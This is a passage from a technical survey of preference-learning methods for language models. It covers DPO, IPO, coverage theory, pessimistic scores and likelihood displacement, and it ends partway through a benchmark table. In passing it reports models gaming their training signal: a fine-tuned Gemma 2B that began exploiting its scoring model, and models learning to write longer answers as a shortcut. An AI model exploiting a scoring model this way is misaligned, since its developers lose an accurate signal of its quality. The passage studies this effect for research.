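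The condition is also sufficient. When the actions are sorted by score, some action below the widest gap between neighbours must have beaten one above it. The loss on that comparison grows without limit as the gap widens, so the scores can't spread apart indefinitely without increasing the loss, and a minimum exists. The minimizing scores are unique up to a shared constant because the loss is strictly convex in the score differences between compared actions, and those differences determine all the others.

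IPO has a weaker requirement, which is that comparisons connect all the actions. The direction of the wins doesn't matter for this requirement, because IPO's squared error rises on both sides of the target.

| Comparisons | Bradley–Terry scores and DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Every split has wins in both directions | finite and unique | finite and unique |
| All actions connected, but some split has wins in one direction only | some gap is infinite | finite and unique |
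| Some split has no comparisons | gap across the split undetermined | gap across the split undetermined |

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, also require only a connected graph. This is enough because they assume a limit on the size of the scores, which rules out infinite gaps.

### An action that only loses

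The classical condition most often fails because some action has no wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that with many actions and few labels, some actions will appear only once or twice and never win. An action that wins each comparison with probability 30% has a 70% chance of having no wins after one comparison, a 17% chance after five and a 3% chance after ten. DPO's exact solution gives an action with no wins probability zero for any τ.

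They test this with a third dataset, D3, and report that DPO ignores the reference policy while IPO lowers the probability of the "unobserved action" gradually as τ falls. As printed, D3 contains only (a, b) and (b, a), which can't produce the reported behaviour. The two labels cancel, so both losses are lowest when the odds of a against b match those of the reference policy, and c appears in neither loss. Random batches would make these odds vary slightly, but they would not drive the probability of c to zero.

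Adding (b, c) does produce it. The pair of a and c remains unobserved, as the paper's text says, but the text mentions two observed preferences and this dataset has three. The labels on a and b still cancel. DPO pushes the gap between b and c to infinity, and IPO sets it to 1/(2τ).

| τ | DPO (a / b / c) | IPO (a / b / c) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.23 |
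| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.498 / 0.498 / 0.003 |

Losing one comparison is weak evidence against action c, and IPO with a moderate τ lowers c's probability only modestly. At τ = 0.1, a single label still reduces that probability almost to zero.

### An action that never appears

In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through the case that D3 as printed actually describes. There are three actions, the reference policy is uniform, and raters only ever compare a with b. The IPO loss then depends on nothing but the ratio of π(a) to π(b). If every label favours a and τ = 1, the best ratio is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, and all of these policies reach the minimum:

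| a | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

DPO has the same problem. Its loss also depends only on the ratio of a's probability to b's, so with an 80% preference for a and τ = 1, it is minimized by any policy in which a is four times as likely as b. Changing τ changes this ratio but does not determine the probability of c.

Training still assigns a probability to an action c that appears in no comparison. If the policy is a softmax with one adjustable logit per action, training never changes the logit for c, because it cancels out of the loss for every comparison. The probability of c can still change, since the probabilities must add up to one. When DPO trains on unanimous labels for a over b, the logit for a grows without limit, and the probabilities of b and c both approach zero, although no rater rejected c.

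The unseen action can also gain probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and IPO trains at τ = 0.25 on labels that favour a over b. Plain gradient descent raises a's logit by 1 and lowers b's by 1. Because b started with most of the probability, it loses more than a gains, and c rises from 0.30 to 0.38.

Unseen actions can't gain probability if the policy starts out uniform. Each step adds to one compared action's number exactly what it takes from another's, so the sum of these numbers stays fixed and, by convexity, the compared actions' total weight never falls below its starting value. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) nevertheless report in *The Importance of Online Data* that unseen responses gained probability in a simulation of this kind, with 500 independent responses, half of which appeared in the data. Something other than the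 basic update must explain this, such as an uneven starting policy or an optimiser that rescales the steps.

#### Generalisation decides

A neural network shares weights across responses, so changing them to separate a from b also changes its output for c. The direction of that change depends on how the network represents the three responses.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose scores depend linearly on two features. The features are (1, 0) for the first response, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third, and raters compare only the first two. According to the paper, DPO will raise the probability of the third response, which is the best, and lower the other two. The printed feature weights, 10 and 1, make the third response the worst, but the claim holds if they are swapped, which gives scores of 1, 5.5 and 10. DPO then learns that the second response beats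 the first by 4.5, and the linear scores imply that the third beats the second by the same amount. With τ = 5 and a uniform reference, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.11, 0.26 and 0.64, so both compared responses fall below their initial 1/3.

A larger simulation used 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and the two-stage method raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell.

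In these examples the scores are linear in the features. Suppose instead that the three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, and raters prefer 200 words to 100 because the short answer leaves something out. A network that has learned "longer is better" will favour the 300-word answer by the same arithmetic, even if the last hundred words are padding. The comparisons are identical in the two cases, so the loss is the same whether the extrapolation is good or bad.

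### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues turn this into a theory of coverage. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that there is a number C such that

π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ C for every policy π and every action a.

Since one possible policy always picks a, this amounts to the reference giving every action a probability of at least 1/C.

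Without global coverage, a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still be terrible. Suppose the reference picks a and b half the time each and never picks c, the true scores of a and b are both zero, and τ = 1. Suppose also that DPO's implicit scores for a and b are both 0.1 too low. The difference between them is still correct, so the policy fits the comparison between a and b exactly. But a and b have probabilities of about 0.45 each, which leaves about 0.095 for c. Because the reference never picks c, the KL divergence from the reference is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with IPO.

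With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its scores under the reference policy. Global coverage is therefore sufficient as well as necessary, but for language models the guarantee is almost useless because C is so large. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, C is already above 10³⁰. The negative result is also a worst case, since it shows that some bad policy fits the data but not that training will produce it.

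The two-stage method needs less coverage if its scores lie between −R and R. The KL divergence of its policy from the reference is then at most 2R/τ, so the data only have to cover policies within that divergence. For example, suppose R = 1, τ = 10, and the reference policy picks an action c 0.1% of the time. A policy within the allowed divergence of 0.2 can pick c at most about 6% of the time, so the ratio of its probability for c to the reference probability is at most about 63, compared with 1,000 without the limit on divergence.

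An exact second stage does even better. Its closed form implies that no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(2R/τ), which is 1.22 in the example. This protection depends heavily on τ, since at τ = 0.1 the limit is 485 million.

The advantage comes from averaging the divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), over the policy's own choices. If training starts to favour an unseen response, that response appears in the policy's samples and the penalty rises. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so it cannot detect this shift.

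The two-stage method's protection also depends partly on the limit on the scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would defeat this method too if the scoring model gave c an arbitrarily high score. They consider this unrealistic because engineers routinely clip or normalise scores during reinforcement learning. DPO is not routinely limited in this way, but restricting its policies to the matching range would protect it similarly.

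#### Adding the KL penalty back to DPO

Their practical proposal, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), minimises the DPO loss plus λ KL(π ‖ π₀), estimating the KL term from fresh samples of the policy. It needs no new labels or scoring model. When 80% of raters prefer a to b and c never appears, DPO at τ = 1 leaves the probability of c undetermined. With a uniform reference, even a very small λ selects a single policy (0.50 for a, 0.12 for b and 0.38 for c).

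Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did when training continued for five passes over the data. HyPO still trailed the two-stage method with PPO, which suggests that coverage doesn't fully explain the gap. A DPO run with a larger τ might also have stayed closer to the reference, but the table doesn't include one.

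When every label prefers a, the policy that always picks a can still be optimal despite the extra penalty. With a uniform reference and two actions, this policy adds a divergence penalty of only λ log 2, while its DPO loss falls to zero. For one label and τ = 0.1, it is therefore still optimal for any λ below about 0.99.

### Pessimistic scores

Another approach is to lower the score of any action the data say little about. Suppose a beat b in 60% of 400 comparisons, while c beat a in three out of four. Setting the score of a to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit and its approximate standard errors are:

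| Action | Score | Standard error | Score minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | – | 0 |
| b | −0.41 | 0.10 | −0.61 |
| c | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.21 |

The plain fit ranks c first based on four labels. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the two-stage policy assigns the actions probabilities of 0.21/0.14/0.64. Using the pessimistic scores in the last column instead gives 0.54/0.30/0.16.

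Zhu and colleagues analyse a version for scores that are linear in known features. They build a set of plausible scores around the best fit and choose the policy whose worst expected score over that set is highest. They prove that, in a problem with four actions, always choosing the action that scores highest under the best fit falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This can happen because extra labels on well-known pairs don't help with a rarely compared one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

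Their general guarantee is a term of order √(d/n), for d features, multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons determine the best policy's score, so the comparisons don't need to cover bad actions well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in problems of this kind.

The constants in the bound can be large. If scores can range from −5 to 5, the bound includes a factor of about 150. The guarantee also requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold.

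Pessimistic scores also need a baseline, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The table measures uncertainty relative to a. Relative to c, the pessimistic scores would be −3.41 for a, −3.82 for b and 0 for c, so the method would choose c, the action it is meant to penalize. Zhu and colleagues recommend a baseline that is common in the data.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines pessimism with the KL penalty in two ways. One version subtracts the uncertainty from each action's score before applying the closed form, as in the example, and works with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other subtracts the uncertainty of the policy's average features. It is harder to compute but has a sharper guarantee. With the reference policy as the baseline, it also does at least as well as the reference with high probability,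 whatever the data cover.

Nobody has an exact set of plausible scores for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary KL penalty is a rough substitute because it keeps the policy near familiar responses. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty is too weak for a guarantee that requires coverage of only the best policy. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference can choose a response 10% of the time even if the reference would produce it only twice in a million samples.

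### The chi-squared penalty

A penalty that reacts more strongly to such ratios is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

The policy just described has a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000. A limit of 1 would hold the rare response to 0.14%.

Maximising the expected score minus (τ/2)χ² gives

π(a)/π₀(a) = 1 + (s(a) − m)/τ,

where m is the average score under the reference, as long as no probability comes out negative. The ratio now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. A score 10τ above average multiplies the reference probability by 11. With the KL penalty, the corresponding factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, before normalisation.

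χPO, a variant of DPO, replaces log(π/π₀) in the offline loss with log(π/π₀) + π/π₀, which corresponds to penalising both the KL and χ² divergences from π₀. As with pessimistic scores, its guarantee requires the data to cover the policy one hopes to match, but not every possible policy.

In the small examples, χPO still leaves the probability of c undetermined if labels on a and b split evenly and c never appears. With a uniform reference, the loss is lowest whenever a and b have equal probability, regardless of the probability of c. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that the compared actions are sampled from the reference, where c has a probability of one third and would soon appear. If every label favours a, the logarithm still drives the probability of b to zero for any τ unless something caps the difference. The stronger penalty also holds back excellent rare responses,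 because it applies equally to them and to rare responses with overestimated scores.

### Asking for more comparisons

If raters are still available, the simplest remedy for missing comparisons is to collect them. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference is least certain given the existing comparisons. With 100 labels on a and b and 100 on b and c, the estimated difference between a and c has roughly twice the variance of the estimate for either labelled pair, so a and c come next. An action with no comparisons has unlimited uncertainty, so it comes first.

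This rule selects bad actions for labeling as readily as good ones. Xiong and colleagues instead collect batches of comparisons between responses from two policies. The first policy is the current best guess, fitted without pessimism. The second is the one whose responses are most uncertain relative to the first. If the existing data are already diverse, the reference policy can serve as the second policy.

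In the example with four labels on c, the best-guess policy picks c 64% of the time, so the next batch includes many comparisons with c. If c's high score was due to chance, the new labels lower it. Uncertainty about an action is therefore a reason to collect more comparisons when raters are available, but a reason to avoid the action when the dataset is fixed.

Developers already collect comparisons in rounds. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta typically did this weekly, showing raters responses from new models. No number of rounds will cover every possible text, but each new batch covers what the current policy writes.

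### Accepted and rejected responses without pairs

Sometimes the data contain no comparisons at all, only a list of responses that people accepted or rejected. A program that fails its tests, for example, is a rejected response without a better alternative. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, propose an objective that can use either kind of label:

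α × average log π over accepted responses − (1 − α) × average log π over rejected responses − β KL(π₀ ‖ π).

When training uses only accepted responses (α = 1), no KL term is needed. The best policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of the accepted responses, so a response that nobody accepted gets probability zero unless the policy is a network that generalises to it.

Rejected responses on their own (α = 0) do need the KL term, because without it the objective grows forever as a rejected response's probability approaches zero. Write r(a) for the share of rejected examples that are a. Collecting the terms in log π(a) gives the solution

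π(a) = (βπ₀(a) − r(a)) / (β − 1),

provided that βπ₀(a) is larger than r(a) for every action. Suppose the reference is uniform over three actions and raters reject only c. The condition is then β > 3. At β = 4 the policy is 0.44/0.44/0.11, and as β falls to 3 the probability of c goes to zero.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the ideal β as one divided by the share of the reference's responses that raters reject. At that value, learning from rejections gives the same policy as learning from acceptances. In most of their experiments, half the sampled responses counted as rejected, so the ideal value was 2, which they used when learning from rejections alone. In simulated control tasks, values of 1 or less did not work well.

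Accept-only learning removes an unlabelled action, as if people had rejected it, while reject-only learning multiplies its reference probability by β/(β − 1), as if people had accepted it. At β = 2, this doubles the probability. Both methods determine the action's probability, whereas DPO and IPO leave it undetermined.

In a robot stacking task, they labelled the first 40,000 of 140,000 recorded episodes and compared combinations of three training signals.

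| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted steps | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, with few good examples among many bad ones. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, which learned fastest with both kinds of label. Partway through that run, however, it began to exploit the scoring model, and its win rate in an independent comparison dropped. The labels in this test came from a scoring model that had learned from pairwise comparisons, so the test does not show how well the method works when people supply only acceptances or rejections.

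### Partial orders

All these methods assume that a missing comparison has an answer that nobody has collected yet. Early work on preference-based reinforcement learning allowed for pairs that have no answer. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues start from a partial order over sequences of states and actions, in which two sequences can be incomparable. For example, one medical treatment may be better than another on one criterion and worse on a second. Fürnkranz and colleagues object to forcing both criteria onto one scale, and cite a study that scored a patient's death as −60.

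Policies are then harder to rank, because there is no average score. Fürnkranz and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if, for every outcome x, the first is at least as likely as the second to produce x or something better. Suppose D is the best outcome, A is the worst, and B and C lie between them but can't be compared with each other.

| Probability of | First policy | Second policy |
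|---|---|---|
| at least A | 1 | 1 |
| at least B (B or D) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| at least C (C or D) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy dominates the second. But if one policy always produced B and another always produced C, neither would dominate. A policy is optimal in this framework if no other policy dominates it, and there may be many optimal policies.

Their algorithm also works when some pairs of actions were never compared in a particular situation, as in chess, where annotators comment on only a few moves per position. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions, using every situation in which that pair has a label, and then ranks the actions by the classifiers' votes. Training time grows with the number of recorded preferences, not with the number of possible pairs. However, the number of classifiers makes the method impractical for large sets of actions. Ten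 actions need 45 classifiers, and the possible responses of a language model would need far more than any computer could store.

The algorithm outputs a complete ranking, so it orders even incomparable actions. DPO and IPO also order any two actions connected by a chain of other comparisons, because each method assigns a definite log-ratio gap to every connected pair.

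## Language models with one comparison per prompt

Most preference datasets for language models, like Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, have two responses and one label for each prompt. Every prompt in these datasets therefore has both a unanimous label and missing comparisons.

### What the exact solution leaves open

For a prompt with winner w and loser l, the DPO loss approaches zero only if π(l)/π(w) also approaches zero, as with two actions and unanimous labels. If the probabilities can vary freely, the set of exact solutions therefore doesn't depend on the reference policy or τ. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves this for datasets in which no response appears in two comparisons. A policy is a solution if it gives every loser zero probability and every winner some positive probability, however small.

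These solutions can differ greatly. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Deleting that response from the reference policy and rescaling the rest gives an exact solution that nobody could distinguish from the reference. A policy that writes w once in a billion attempts and gibberish otherwise is also an exact solution.

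With IPO, the odds of w against l do depend on the reference policy, but they are only one number per prompt, and the model will almost never write either response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum if every response has a positive chance of entering a comparison and, as in the small examples, the preferences are not unanimous. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt falls far short of these conditions.

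The labels can therefore change what the model writes only if it generalises from the two labelled responses to others, and the loss doesn't determine how it generalises.

### What keeps trained models near the reference

Trained models usually stay much closer to the reference than the exact solution requires. Common explanations are early stopping, small learning rates and parameters shared across prompts, and the evidence is strongest for early stopping.

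In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They made one pass over the data in batches of 128, so each label contributed to only one of about 720 updates. The KL divergence from the reference model rose almost continuously and was still rising when training stopped.

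The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the optimiser rescaled gradients so that each update typically moved a weight by about that amount. Even a weight that moved in the same direction every time would shift by only about 0.0003 over the run. The learning rate may therefore have limited how much the model changed, but the researchers held it fixed, so its effect can't be separated from that of stopping early.

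τ also affects the result when training stops early, as in the two-action calculation. When the log-ratio gap reaches 15, the DPO weight on a comparison has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0006 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.18 at τ = 0.1, but only to 0.46 at τ = 0.01.

The evidence on shared parameters is mixed. A network that uses the same weights for every prompt can't fit each pair separately, which should limit how far it moves. But the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same settings. If limited capacity were the main restraint, the smallest model should have moved least.

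Shared parameters can also make a better response less likely than under the reference policy and a worse one more likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* constructs an example where this happens even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, because the policy can't represent the true scores.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, but the gap can widen while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and defines it as a net drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss falls.

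The effect can be large. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 comparisons from the Anthropic data, making five or six passes rather than the single pass in the Reddit experiments. On average, the log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of preferred responses by 11.90. The gap widened by 14.45, as intended, but a typical preferred response became about 150,000 times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also occurs on test data.

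Researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to long responses, interference between prompts or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues show that none of these is necessary for the drop to occur. They trained models on a single prompt, with one token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

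| Model | Label | Probability of the preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

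A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but some shifts reverse the answer, such as from "No" to "Yes". These reversals tend to happen when the two labelled answers are similar in meaning.

Razin and colleagues explain this in terms of the model's internal vectors. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, and it also has a vector for each possible next token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the text's. Training on a label moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. If those two tokens have similar vectors, the vectors mostly cancel, and the remainder may point towards a third token.

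Suppose the token vectors are single numbers that measure strength of denial: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives −1, so training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the model towards weaker denial. Moving one unit in that direction multiplies the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by exp(−2), exp(−3) and exp(2), respectively, before rescaling.

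| | No | Never | Yes | Log-ratio gap, No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| After one unit | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After three units | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 3 |

The gap widens in the direction the label indicates. IPO at τ = 0.5 would reach its target and stop at the second row, where Yes already has 75% of the probability. DPO would continue past the third row. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they used IPO in the single-prompt experiments.

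For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H(y) be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of response y. The score is

H(w)·H(l) − H(w)·H(w),

and a higher score means more similar responses. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by GPT-4, and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs at different points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the further its preferred responses fell. In the groups with low scores, preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which an earlier study had proposed as a predictor, was not informative.

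The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one, because nearly all these vectors have positive inner products with one another. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise the score for length before using it to filter data.

### Probability that moves to other responses

Another mechanism, the squeezing effect, concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model is partway through a rejected response, and the next token is A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and the rejected token C with 0.01. One step of size 1 on the logits changes these probabilities to 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so B loses about half its probability although no rater objected to it.

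This didn't happen in the small examples because the winner and the loser shared one softmax, so raising the winner lowered the other logits by exactly as much as lowering the loser raised them. In a language model, the two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ, and after that token these two effects no longer cancel.

In the Pythia-410M run, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to steep directions of the loss, along which updates against rejected responses grow fastest. It proposes an optimiser that avoids steep regions.

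Rafailov and colleagues built a model of text generation small enough to track every possible response. A recurrent network chooses among three actions three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained it on three sequences and then on a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method called SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, at τ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs gave quite different results, as expected from a loss with many solutions.

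### When displacement does harm

The likelihood of preferred responses can fall even when training is going well. The reference model has usually been trained on these responses already. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if it matches their distribution exactly, the average log-ratio of a preferred response equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is negative for every policy except the reference, so any change to the policy would lower the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. In their experiments, as the preferred responses became less likely, win rates first rose and then fell.

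The match is only approximate, though, so preferred responses often become less likely, but not always. Some of the variants that Mouiche and Bahi tested made them slightly more likely on held-out data, which would be impossible with an exact match.

The clearest harm appears in a safety test by Razin and colleagues. They sampled two responses per prompt from each of two language models that already refused most unsafe requests, labelled refusals as better, and broke ties with a scoring model. They then trained each model with DPO to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

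For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", because it lowers the probability of refusals in general and so raises the probability of compliance. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced the refusal rate.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. They rose by more than they did with training on all the data plus a term that directly rewards the preferred response. Using so little data would by itself limit a drop in refusals, but it wouldn't explain the increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

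*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning. Displacement likely contributed, since a problem has few correct responses and probability taken from a correct response will probably go to an incorrect one.

Some of what researchers call displacement doesn't fit the definition. *ACPO* (2026) reports that during DPO training of a vision-language model, the preferred response's implicit reward rose early and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's reward was about −25. If zero marks the reference policy, as is standard, the preferred response was still more likely than before training.

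### Ways to limit displacement

Most proposed fixes weaken the training signal that lowers the rejected response's probability, or stop it at a finite point. The table gives changes in average log-probability from Mouiche and Bahi's tests with Pythia-410M on the Anthropic data.

| Method | Winner–loser gap | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
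| DPO after extended supervised training | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response by the same schedule for all pairs. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the policy's implicit scores towards a fixed target. Gate-DPO, the researchers' own method, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

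g = σ(50(s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The factor is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02, so the method largely stops pushing once a response is already unlikely.

IPO, Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO also ended with smaller gaps than DPO, which makes the comparison uneven. If the drop for preferred responses under DPO grew in proportion to the gap, it would have been about 7 when the gap reached 8.48. IPO's drop at that gap was 0.95, so its smaller gap probably explains only part of its smaller drop.

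These figures measure likelihood, and a model can keep the preferred responses likely without writing better ones. Mouiche and Bahi therefore add pairwise evaluations of the generated answers and report that these favour gated training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to keep preferred responses likely by replacing the KL divergence in the regulariser with other measures of distance.

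### Sweeping the regularisation parameter

A smaller τ lets the policy move further from the reference, which at first improves the policy and then makes it worse. This decline is called over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues measured it by training with seven values of τ for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC, at all three model sizes. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

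Win rates formed a hump when plotted against KL divergence. The researchers fitted a law that Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 for reinforcement learning with a learned score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the law is

gain in quality = d(A − B log d),

where A and B are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(A/B − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = exp(A/B), which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A quadratic curve in d fitted the win rates about as well, so the data support the hump more than this particular formula.

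*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the curve and its peak must depend on the number of comparisons used to learn the score. A value of τ that works on one dataset may therefore be too small for one with fewer labels.

Over-optimisation also happened early. In runs with a small τ, performance usually peaked after about a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and then declined. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those updates. A single pass over the data, the usual stopping point, was too long for these runs.

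The training loss doesn't show when the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that the policy ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both the training measures and the win rate. Deciding when to stop training therefore requires sampling answers and having them judged.

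Model size also affected over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of it almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test larger models, so it is unclear how far this trend continues.

One shortcut models learn is writing longer answers. In the sweep, length explained more of the variation in the policy's implicit scores for small models and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

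#### A different τ for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts τ for each pair instead of using a single value for every comparison. At every step, the method uses the logit-mixing formula of Liu and colleagues to estimate the policy for a slightly smaller and a slightly larger τ. It lowers τ for a pair if the smaller value would separate the winner from the loser more clearly, and raises τ if the larger value would.

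The mixing formula works one token at a time, so it is not exact for whole responses. If it were, the log-odds of the winner would change in proportion to h, and the test would only check whether h is positive. The method would then lower τ for pairs on which the policy has moved towards the winner and raise it for the rest. As it is, some pairs give neither result and keep their τ.

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the Anthropic data at τ = 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model, and ε-DPO also achieved better win rates relative to its KL divergence. TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training, led to larger KL divergences than either method.

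The reason for the improvement is less clear. An older method, β-DPO, raises τ for pairs with a large gap, which is roughly the opposite of ε-DPO's rule. For models trained from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3% with DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. The DPO and β-DPO figures come from other papers, so differences in training may have contributed to the gaps. If opposite rules both beat a fixed τ, the choice of which pairs get a higher τ may matter less than the overall amount of regularisation.

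### Does IPO control the divergence better?

The three-action examples suggest that IPO should stay closer to the reference than DPO does, and the sweep supports this. IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same parameter value and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Part of this follows from how β is scaled. Rafailov and colleagues write the IPO loss as (βh − 1)², so its target gap is 1/β. At that gap, whatever β is, DPO predicts a preference of only 73%, and its gradient still has more than half its initial weight. IPO's lower divergence at equal β is therefore expected. The flatter win-rate curve of the largest IPO model is better evidence, because it covers the whole range of β.

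Better control hasn't produced better benchmark results. The table shows scores that Lee and colleagues compiled for models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. All except those for ε-DPO come from the report on SimPO, another variant of DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
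|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
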